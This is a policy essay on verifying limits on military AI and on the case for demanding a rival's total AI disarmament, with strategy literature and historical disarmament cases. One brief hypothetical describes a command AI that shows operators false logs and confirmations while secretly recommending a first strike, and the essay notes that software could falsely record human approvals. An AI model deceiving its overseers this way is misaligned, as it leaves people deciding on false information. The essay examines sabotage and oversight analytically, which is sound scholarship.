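A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons by itself would cover one function in very few systems, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably couldn't observe whether a state complied. The main evidence would be national statements about who may order a launch and how. A state could also demonstrate a physical switch that only a person can close. Inspectors could examine the switch without reading any code, but they could not rule out a second circuit, and nuclear powers' launch systems are among their most closely guarded secrets.

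A state might also keep the switch but leave the real decision to software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a hypothetical command system that shows its operators flawless logs and an ally's confirmations, but disregards both in its internal reasoning, which leads it to recommend a first strike. A person would still order the strike, but would be relying on false information.

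This case is invented, but people have had to overrule a faulty warning system before. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Requiring a human to turn the key would not guarantee that an officer had the time, information and authority to question the warning.

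### Human control and attack records

A general duty of human control would apply to every attack, so the most direct evidence would be a record of each one. The control station could store the picture the operator saw, the software version, the operator's command and the time. It could also calculate a hash of each entry combined with the previous hash, so that altering one entry would change every later hash. If the owner gave the latest hash to a neutral body every evening, any later change to that day's records would be detectable, and the hash would disclose nothing about the owner's operations.

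If investigators examined these records after a border clash, the state that came under attack could choose which attacks to investigate, because it would know where and when it had lost vehicles. Chip inspectors lack this advantage because they choose from the owner's own list. A missing record would count against the owner, and the recorded times could show whether an operator had time to consider each attack before approving it. For example, an operator who approved 40 attacks in ten minutes had an average of 15 seconds for each.

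The hashes would show that nobody had changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true. Software could write "approved" every time it attacked. The owner could require each operator to sign approvals with a personal card, but it could also leave the card in the machine. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any record it carries, and jamming can stop it from sending the record home first. Armies at war would also be reluctant to show each other their sensor images. Attack records would therefore be more useful to a government that wants to supervise its own forces, or to show that a single incident was an accident, than to one that needs proof of a hostile state's compliance.

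### The elements agreed in September 2026

The weapons convention's expert group adopted its elements of an instrument on the night of 4 September 2026, and the November conference later extended the talks. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a preparatory meeting, which was automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table lists the main elements and the evidence another state could hope to obtain.

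| Element | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A description of autonomous weapons by what they are capable of doing | A demonstration can prove that a weapon has the capability | It cannot prove that a weapon lacks it |
| The law of war applies, with restrictions on systems that cannot comply | The visible results of attacks | An unlawful result may come from a fault, an order or bad information |
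| Control and human judgment, to ensure compliance with the law | Attack records, operators' rules and training | The owner holds nearly all of it |
| Measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and effects | Test reports and manuals | The owner chooses what to release |
| Responsibility and accountability | Public investigations and trials | Armed forces can keep inquiries secret |

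In den Bosch's summary does not mention inspections. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, or to maintain constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Of the elements, the description helps an inspector most. According to the United Nations transcript of the group's last session before adoption, In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of the system's intended purpose or primary function. If a drone has both a piloted and an autonomous mode, an inspector therefore needs to show only that the autonomous mode exists, even if the owner says it bought the drone for piloted missions.

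Another distinction in the same explanation would be much harder to check. If officers send a weapon to attack a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the group of targets themselves. If they tell the weapon to look for a class of target, such as tanks, and it chooses which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. A rival that lost six tanks could not tell which instruction the officers had given. States have exploited narrow wording before. Lamberth and Scharre recall that the rules before the First World War prohibited poison gas only when it was released from projectiles, and Germany used canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres.

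Earlier drafts included more that could be checked. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, was the closest of these to a requirement for attack records. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Under that approach, a state could set its own standard and comply with it without disclosing it to anyone else.

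Supporters of the deleted terms did not all agree on their meaning. One delegation that was willing to accept "predictable" and "explainable" said that the words also had separate technical meanings, and that a system needed to be predictable and explainable only enough to inform human judgment. The deletion is still a loss for verification, because a future treaty will need an agreed measure of those qualities before anyone can test for them.

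The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These rules would be easier to check after an attack than a duty of human control, because the side that was attacked can see what a weapon hit even if it can't see who approved the attack. Investigators would still have to establish that the weapon was autonomous and that it hadn't missed its intended target.

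### Rules without inspectors

Lamberth and Scharre call the ability to verify compliance essential to an agreement's long-term success, yet some of the rules they describe have lasted without inspectors. A 1995 protocol to the weapons convention prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The rule depends on what a laser's designers intended, not on its power, which inspectors could measure. The ban has held so far. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier report by Scharre and Lamberth for the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes this partly to the ban's narrow scope. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up little of military value.

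The rules for submarines before the First World War failed because obeying them was too dangerous. They required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but a submarine on the surface was vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship. Better inspection would not have saved these rules, since everyone could see when a submarine broke them.

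Governments can accept unverified rules without opening their bases to a rival, and if the rules are clear, commanders and manufacturers know what to avoid. Fear of retaliation can help enforce the rules. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to a violation by the other. Retaliation can also destroy a rule after an accidental violation. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but this restraint collapsed after German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

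Retaliation can deter violations only if the other side notices them. Permanently blinded soldiers would be evidence that an army had used a forbidden laser, but a tank crew cannot tell whether a human approved the shot that hit them. The laser ban is therefore a better precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would leave visible victims, than for a general duty of human control. Like the submarine rules, that duty could also give commanders a strong reason to break it, if waiting for approval meant losing to a faster enemy or losing a drone whenever jamming cut its radio link.

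Compliance with a ban on autonomous nuclear launch would be just as hard for a rival to verify, but most leaders have their own reasons to comply. They don't want a software error to start a nuclear war, and they don't want to give up the decision to launch. But a government might see an automatic launch system as its best deterrent if it expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could order a reply.

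## The argument for demanding total disarmament

Limits on chips, weapons and their use would all leave a suspicious government with some doubt. It might decide that the only safe amount of military AI in a dangerous rival's hands is none. Since no government has publicly made that demand, the best case for it has to come from writers who argue for something close to it, such as cutting off China's chips, sabotaging a rival's most advanced projects or fighting a war until the enemy can't start another. The argument has five premises:

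1. A lead in military AI could be decisive, and the leader could keep it.
2. The rival cannot credibly promise to respect a ceiling.
3. Inspectors could not verify a ceiling in time to stop a breakout.
4. The demanding side can enforce a demand for zero at an acceptable cost.
5. The demanding side can keep the rival safe once it has disarmed.

If all five premises hold, the government should demand that its rival give up military AI entirely. Premises 2 and 3 rule out a ceiling only if both are true. A rival's promise matters little if inspectors would catch cheating at once, and slow inspection does little harm if the rival has no reason to cheat. The premises are not independent, because a decisive lead would also make it harder to keep the disarmed rival safe. If they were independent, someone who thought each was 70% likely would give all five together a 17% chance.

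### Could one state keep a decisive lead?

The fear behind demands for total disarmament is mostly about future frontier models, since a rival can often copy today's target-recognition software or learn to fool it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a lasting monopoly on power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such a state could use superhuman AI scientists to develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than any rival could respond, and might even free itself from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The most likely route to this advantage is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next.

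If recursive self-improvement makes research ten times faster and one state starts six months before its rival, that state makes five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival begins. If the rival then follows the same path, it reaches each stage six months after the leader, so the delay never grows. The leader can make its advantage permanent only by using those six months to stop the rival, for example by disabling its data centres. A lasting lead would therefore depend on the leader's willingness to act against its rival as well as on the technology.

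In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either leading country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI does AI research alone, could turn a gap of months into a decisive one. Their answer has become more plausible since they gave it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can watch its research directly, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. But AI does not yet do this research alone.

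The argument also requires faster research to produce military power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in frontier models would do so when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances still matter. A new missile defence would need thousands of interceptors, and a rival would probably notice the factories. Cyberattacks need no factories, so the premise is more convincing for them than for most weapons. The lead also might not last. A RAND study of July 2026 suggests that states that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with its accidents and disruptions. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* predicts that export controls will delay China's development of very powerful AI but not prevent it.

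Governments may act on the premise that the first state to reach AGI will win everything, even if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see this belief as dangerous in itself because it gives states a reason to race regardless of the consequences. They propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive a rival's temporary lead. If that worked, Washington would have less need to disarm other states.

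Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Hendrycks and Khoja share the worry, since people would supervise very little of a recursion. A demand that only the rival disarm would leave this danger in place, because the side making the demand could still start its own recursion. If loss of control is the main fear, it supports a limit on both sides.

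### Fear of betrayal and complete victory

The second premise has a parallel in war, where a government that expects its enemy to break any settlement may refuse to settle. Dan Reiter's 2009 book *How Wars End* studies this choice. A better ceasefire line does not help a state that expects a new attack in five years, so the state may fight on until it can occupy the enemy's country, replace its government or destroy its ability to fight. One of Reiter's cases is Britain in May 1940, when France was collapsing and the war cabinet discussed whether to explore terms. Britain fought on, largely because ministers did not believe that Hitler would keep an agreement. If governments fought only to learn who was stronger, such defeats should have made Britain readier to compromise.

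Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) distinguishes wars that begin because both sides are too optimistic from wars that begin because one side fears its own decline. The first kind tend to end fairly soon, since both sides learn from the fighting who is stronger. The second kind last longer and kill more people, since a battle doesn't make the other side's promises any more reliable. The defender may then conclude that its attacker is aggressive by nature and will never be safe to deal with, even if circumstances change. The Allies reached this view of Nazi Germany and demanded unconditional surrender. In the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, Brazil and its allies would not make peace with Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López. By the time Brazilian soldiers killed him, a large part of Paraguay's population was dead.

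These cases explain why a frightened government wants its rival to have nothing left, but they don't show that it should always insist on this. In the autumn of 1950, when the United States was winning in Korea, it widened its aim from saving the South to eliminating the Northern regime. It gave up the wider aim after China entered the war, although it trusted the North no more than before. In Reiter's account, fear of betrayal makes complete victory attractive, but a government still has to ask whether it can bear the losses and expense of pursuing it. Both books also study wars in which the sides had already borne much of this burden, while a government that makes a total demand in peacetime would have to start bearing it.

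Dodge and Hochberg take the second premise further than anyone else here. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while US courts would hold American companies to the rules. They infer China's intent from its conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties, but offer no direct evidence of what it plans to do with an AI treaty. They also think China is behind in frontier models and hardware, and would gain by slowing others down while it tried to speed up. The United States could object to an equal ceiling even if it expected China to comply, because it could reach the limit first and have to wait there while China caught up.

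Dodge and Hochberg's German example poses a problem for demanding total disarmament. The Versailles Treaty limited only one side, and they write that the other powers knew of the violations but lacked the will to act. A rival that will cheat on a limit that also binds its opponent has at least as much reason to cheat on a demand that binds only itself.

### Zero also needs inspectors

The third premise has a good deal of support. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviewed Jeremie Harris, whose firm wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government. Harris expects Trump and Xi to seek an emergency halt after an AI disaster that kills many people, but says that current technology could not confirm with confidence that China had stopped. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign,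 with no change that an inspector could see.

But Harris is talking about a complete stop, so doubts about verification count against demanding total disarmament as well as against negotiating limits. A supporter of the demand could reply that the side making it could tolerate a little hidden cheating because it would keep its own systems. That side could also widen the demand to cover all advanced chips, which inspectors can recognise more easily than military software.

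A government that might have traded away its targeting software would resist this wider demand much more strongly. So the harder military AI is to verify, the more the argument depends on the fourth premise, enforcement.

### Enforcement by denying chips

The least violent way to enforce the demand is to deny the rival what it needs. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it also has a commercial interest in restricting their access to these chips and tools.

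Dodge and Hochberg reach the same policy by rejecting negotiation altogether. They want Washington to deny China and its partners chips, cloud computing, software and trained people, and to press its allies to do the same. This approach would not require promises from Beijing or inspections of Chinese laboratories.

They also give reasons to doubt that denying China these supplies could achieve total disarmament. They cite estimates that the West's control over the supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, this means that between a quarter and a half of the advantage would remain after ten years, so the West would have to enforce a permanent demand with a shrinking advantage. The existing controls also have gaps. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than 50 public tenders found at least eleven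 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Stricter policing could close some of these routes, but it would not remove the chips and models that China already has.

The side making the demand may also hurt its own industry. In the journal version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg describe a vague June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. In response, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release.

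### Enforcement by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a threat of force, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects and, if it sees a bid for dominance, tries to disable the project before the bid succeeds. It can start with covert hacking, escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, destroy the data centres with missiles. In theory, no state makes the bid because each knows the others would respond this way. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough, because a state might fear that a rival will lose control of its AI as well as fearing that the rival will succeed.

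The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while the AI version threatens to stop a project before it produces anything. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the saboteur can remain anonymous, since a developer who expects sabotage from somebody has reason enough to hold back. They also think the targets are exposed, because a frontier data centre costs billions of dollars, gives off too much heat to hide easily underground and often belongs to a company with lax security.

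This proposal is narrower than a demand for total disarmament. It forbids any bid for dominance, particularly through recursive self-improvement by AI, but lets every state keep its ordinary military AI. It also binds the United States as much as China. A government that wanted its rival to have no military AI would have to use the same tools against every targeting program and planning aid, most of which don't need a giant data centre.

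Even the narrower threat requires a state to know how far its rival has progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that it often would not know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm might matter more and leave no visible sign. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come too fast for anyone to react, and spies would have to watch many laboratories at once. The same spying could help a state steal the secrets it needed to get ahead, so its rival might not tolerate it. Arnold adds that China can probably observe American laboratories more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones. That would seriously weaken an American demand on China,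 because Washington would be enforcing it with worse information.

American analysts might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, or they might miss a real sprint. Either error could be disastrous. Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whatever policy states adopted. In their view, announced warnings, graduated sabotage and agreed verification would make panic less likely. They also say that in most projections superintelligence arrives months or years after a recursion starts, which would give rivals time to act. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the narrow threat, since a recursion would probably use a very large number of chips. It supports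 a total demand much less, because the demanding side would have to find small projects as well as enormous ones.

### When a preventive attack seems to pay

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models similar decisions about nuclear weapons. In the model, one state may build a bomb, and another sees its progress only imperfectly. If they have no deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Even when both governments act rationally, the builder sometimes finishes first, and the observer sometimes attacks a programme that was nowhere near success.

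A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a state has one last chance to attack a rival's AI project. An attack pays if

**p × s × L > C**

where p is the chance that the project is about to succeed, s is the chance that the attack stops it, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the cost of attacking. With invented numbers and a cost of 20, the results are as follows.

| Loss if the rival succeeds | Chance that the attack works | Attack pays if p is above | Chance that an attack at that threshold is mistaken |
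|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4% | 96% |

The more strongly a government believes the first premise, the larger L becomes and the less evidence the government needs before it attacks. A government that thought a rival's AI would end its independence might bomb a data centre when it was only 4% confident in its suspicion, and such suspicions would usually be wrong.

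Better intelligence would reduce such mistakes, but Bas and Coe find that improved monitoring can also encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that an observer who expects good warning can wait to act, which makes the early stages of a programme safer for the builder.

An attack might also harm the attacker far more than is assumed in the table. Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China has nuclear weapons and could respond in many ways. American data centres are just as large and hot as Chinese ones, so the demanding side would risk losing the AI it meant to keep. If it protected its own sites first, China could take this as preparation for an attack.

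Sabotage may also fail to persuade the rival to give anything up. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state which stops its programme loses roughly what it would lose if an attack destroyed it. If sabotage has a 70% chance of ending the programme, a state that refuses to comply still has a 30% chance of keeping it, while one that complies loses it for certain. The threat can therefore produce compliance only if refusing would bring some further loss or complying would bring some reward. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still be useful because it slows the rival and makes it spend money on protection, but slowing a programme does not achieve disarmament.

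### Why the disarmed side has to be safe

Much of the writing on enforcement focuses on how to punish a rival for refusing and gives little attention to what happens after the rival agrees. The omission is understandable, since a government that knows it has no plan to attack may assume that others know it too. Hendrycks and Khoja avoid this mistake in discussing superintelligence, writing that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use it only peacefully. A disarmed rival would have even less reason to be reassured, since it would have given up its means of response.

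In the earlier example of a bargain worth 10 in total, the arming side expected to get 2 from a conflict. Suppose that the demanding side promises it 4 if it disarms. If the demanding side then breaks its word, the disarmed state will be left with 0.5, because it can no longer defend itself well. When q is the chance that the promise holds, disarming is better than a conflict if

**4q + 0.5(1 − q) > 2**

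which requires q to be above about 43%. If the rival is sure that an attack will follow, q is zero and disarming is worth only 0.5. A larger promise then makes no difference.

The demanding side could instead make refusal worse for the rival. If heavier threats cut the value of a conflict to the rival from 2 to 1, the rival would need only a 14% chance that the promise holds in order to comply. But the same threats could persuade the rival that the demanding side wants to destroy it. If its confidence in the promise fell to 10%, it would still refuse. So a threat can secure compliance only if the rival also believes that compliance will end the danger. Any government would consider the records of Iraq, Libya and Iran before trusting such an assurance.

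A rival can also misread an assurance given in good faith. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis exercise from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to show restraint. The Chinese team thought the carrier had moved to a better position for combat, where it would be harder for China to hit. The disarmed state would have to make the same kind of judgement about the demanding side's AI, most of which it couldn't see.

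The disarmed side would be safer with protection that the demanding side could not easily take away, such as the nuclear weapons China would still have after giving up military AI. But under the first premise, advanced AI could be decisive, perhaps even against nuclear forces. If that is right, China's missiles would not keep it safe. If the missiles would keep it safe, American missiles would presumably protect the United States from a Chinese lead in AI too, and Washington would have less reason to demand total disarmament. A supporter of the demand can avoid this dilemma only by finding another way to protect the disarmed side, such as strict limits on the demanding side's own AI, which would make the demand more like a mutual agreement.

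### Other answers to the same fears

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, proposed a more generous way to get a rival to stop competing. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, delay its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported it. Its adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing with a stronger opponent.

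The offer gives the rival a reason to comply that sabotage does not, but it leaves the rival dependent on the coalition, which could stop sharing. An example is the suggestion in China Books Review's *Before parity* that Washington give China tightly controlled access to Anthropic's Mythos in exchange for restraint. If China could use the model only through American servers, Washington could switch it off in a crisis. If China received the weights, its armed forces could adapt the model. The coalition would also need time to build its lead, and during that time a rival that expected to become weaker would have a reason to act early, as Fearon described.

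Amodei later asked less of China. In a June 2026 essay, he still called for a democratic coalition that shared supply chains and denied access to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he proposed slowing AI progress in three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as democracies could verify their compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep chip restrictions so that China could not overtake the United States during the slowdown. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated the call for coordination with China alongside export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and described a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.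 He now wants a slower race that democracies still lead, rather than total disarmament or equal limits on both sides.

China may be reluctant to accept this combination. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the September plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* objects that a government is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. Falcucci would stress what both sides stand to lose. Better wording might help talks begin, but China would still face the chip controls.

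In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Some Chinese analysts propose a more modest first step, in which governments agree on shared terms for AI risks without adopting fixed prohibitions. Both sides might define what counts as losing control of an AI agent and how serious each kind of incident is, so that a warning would mean the same thing in Washington and Beijing. Such an agreement would reveal few secrets and would not require China to accept permanent inferiority. But either government could use the shared terms and still build whatever it liked, so the agreement would do little for a state that feared its rival's capabilities more than a misunderstanding.

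### When the argument would succeed

A total demand could work against a rival whose military AI depended on something visible and slow to replace, such as a large stock of imported chips. The rival would also have to lack good civilian models, which it could adapt for military use within days. The demanding side would have to be able to cut off the supply or destroy the main sites, and keep doing so for as long as the demand lasted, without provoking retaliation it could not bear. Refusing would have to harm the rival more than giving up the programme would.

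The rival would also have to believe that it would be safe after disarming. It might believe this if it had an ally willing to defend it or weapons that the demanding side's AI could not neutralise. The demanding side could reassure it by accepting limits on its own forces and delivering what it had promised in stages, so that the rival would not have to disarm completely before receiving anything.

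A small state at the start of a military AI programme might meet these conditions if it imported its chips and had a strong protector. China does not meet them, because it makes chips, has capable models and could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American demand that China give up military AI would therefore probably fail today, even if every fear about a Chinese lead were justified. If the United States later built AI that could block nuclear retaliation, it could enforce the demand at less risk. But China would then have much less reason to comply, because it would have lost its best protection against being attacked after it disarmed.

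## How one-sided disarmament demands have turned out

Over the past century, victors and stronger powers have demanded disarmament from Germany, Japan, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Some demands covered a whole capability, while others banned certain weapons and limited the rest. Iran appears twice in the table because the terms changed completely.

| Case | Demand | Offer | Checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
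| Germany, 1919 | Small army and navy, no tanks, submarines or military aircraft | Peace, and talk of later limits for everyone | Allied inspectors until 1927 | Secret violations, then open rearmament in 1935 |
| Germany and Japan, 1945 | Complete disarmament | Little at first, later aid and alliance | Occupying armies | Limited rearmament as American allies |
| Iraq, 1991 | No nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, no missiles with ranges over 150 km | An end to the ban on its oil exports | UN inspectors, 1991–98 and 2002–03 | Iraq largely disarmed but could not prove it, and the United States and Britain invaded |
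| Libya, 2003 | No nuclear or chemical weapons or longer-range missiles | An end to sanctions, diplomatic relations | American, British and international inspectors | Near-complete compliance, then NATO air strikes in 2011 |
| Iran, 2015 | Ceilings on uranium enrichment | Relief from sanctions | Continuous international monitoring | Iran complied, and the United States left in 2018 |
| Iran, 2026 | Reportedly no enrichment, and surrender of its uranium | Relief from sanctions, with the timing in dispute | None in operation at the bombed sites | War, a short-lived accord and deadlock |

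### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 long-service volunteers and its navy to six old battleships and some smaller ships. It banned submarines, tanks, poison gas and military aircraft. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland in the west, but the German government, officer corps and arms manufacturers continued to operate in the rest of the country. A commission of Allied officers supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, and left in January 1927.

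The German army meanwhile preserved skills that inspectors could not remove. It trained pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union and prepared its few soldiers to command much larger units. A front company in the Netherlands designed submarines. These efforts produced very few weapons, and when Hitler took power in 1933 Germany still could not have fought a war against France. But they shortened the time Germany needed to rearm. In March 1935 Hitler announced an army of 36 divisions, compared with the ten that the treaty allowed.

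The physical disarmament therefore lasted about fifteen years. It ended because nobody was willing to enforce the treaty once a German government openly rejected it. Three months after Hitler's announcement, Britain even agreed to let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of the British one. Germany also had a grievance that other governments found hard to dismiss. The treaty presented German disarmament as a first step towards limits for all nations, and the powers had never agreed on those limits for their armies. Hitler would probably have rearmed anyway, but the grievance helped him at home and weakened the case abroad for stopping him.

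### Germany and Japan after 1945

The Allies occupied all of Germany and Japan in 1945, disbanded their armed forces and took control of their governments, so they could inspect any site they liked. Inspection no longer threatened either country's security, because neither had any defences left to hide from the Allies.

The occupiers tried to remove knowledge as well as weapons. American soldiers destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines used for nuclear physics research, and the US secretary of war soon admitted this was a mistake. An Allied law restricted military research in Germany, and both superpowers took German rocket engineers home to work for them.

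In both Japan and West Germany, complete disarmament gave way within about ten years to a lasting set of limits backed by an American guarantee. In July 1950, after North Korea invaded the South, the American commander in Tokyo told Japan to form a police reserve of 75,000, which grew into its present armed forces. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and began to build an army, but promised its allies not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 1990 the two German states accepted a ceiling of 370,000 troops for a united Germany.

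Neither Germany nor Japan returned to conquest after 1945, as Germany had in the 1930s. The obvious difference from 1919 is that the Allies occupied both countries, but they also replaced both regimes and helped rebuild both economies, and the United States stayed to protect Japan and West Germany from the Soviet Union. Two cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most. The Allies also had to win a world war before they could impose their terms.

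### Iraq disarms but cannot prove it

Iraq kept its government after losing the Gulf War of 1991, so its position was closer to Germany's in 1919. Security Council Resolution 687, the ceasefire resolution of April 1991, required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to hand over any material usable in nuclear weapons and accept long-term monitoring. A UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with most of the weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, dealt with the nuclear programme. In return, the Security Council would end the ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, once it agreed that Iraq had complied.

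Iraq cheated at first. Its initial declarations denied that it had biological weapons or a programme to build nuclear ones. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying nuclear equipment. That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons, without inspectors present or proper records, so it had no good way to prove they were gone.

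The inspectors still achieved a great deal. They supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all known nuclear material that Iraq could have used in a weapon. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM demolished the main factory for these agents in 1996.

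The remaining problem was mostly one of accounting. Inspectors traced all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, partly by examining the remains of those it had destroyed. Chemicals left weaker evidence. Iraq eventually declared that it had made and destroyed 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent VX, but inspectors could not confirm how much it had made or how much it had destroyed.

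Although it had largely disarmed, Iraq kept inspectors away from presidential sites and security offices in 1997 and 1998. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons to hide and obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to organise Saddam's overthrow from within. The belief was reasonable. American intelligence had backed a failed coup in 1996 and used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, and in 1998 Congress made his removal official policy. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December, just after the inspectors had left, their targets included the units that guarded him.

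Iraq also had much less to gain from complying than before. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. If complying would not end the sanctions and might help his enemies find him, Saddam had little reason to let inspectors into the remaining sites.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits the late 1990s better than the years before 1995, when Iraq really was hiding a biological weapons programme. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had also wanted Iran to stay uncertain about his weapons. That motive is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's explanation, because full inspection would have exposed his weakness to both Iran and the United States.

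Iraq's obstruction of inspectors made it very hard for the country to clear itself. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a state has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding them. If they find nothing, the government should still be 67% sure. If obstruction has cut the inspectors' chance to 20%, it should still be 76% sure. A clean report then barely reduces suspicion, so the state can look guilty even if it has no weapons.

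Inspectors returned in November 2002 after the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. They found no significant stocks of banned weapons, but they did find that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly somewhat further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq was destroying these missiles under supervision when the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The American-led group that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam hoped to revive his programmes once sanctions ended. Inspections and sanctions had disarmed Iraq but did not reassure the American government, where many officials wanted Saddam removed whatever the inspectors found.

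### Libya's bargain and its sequel

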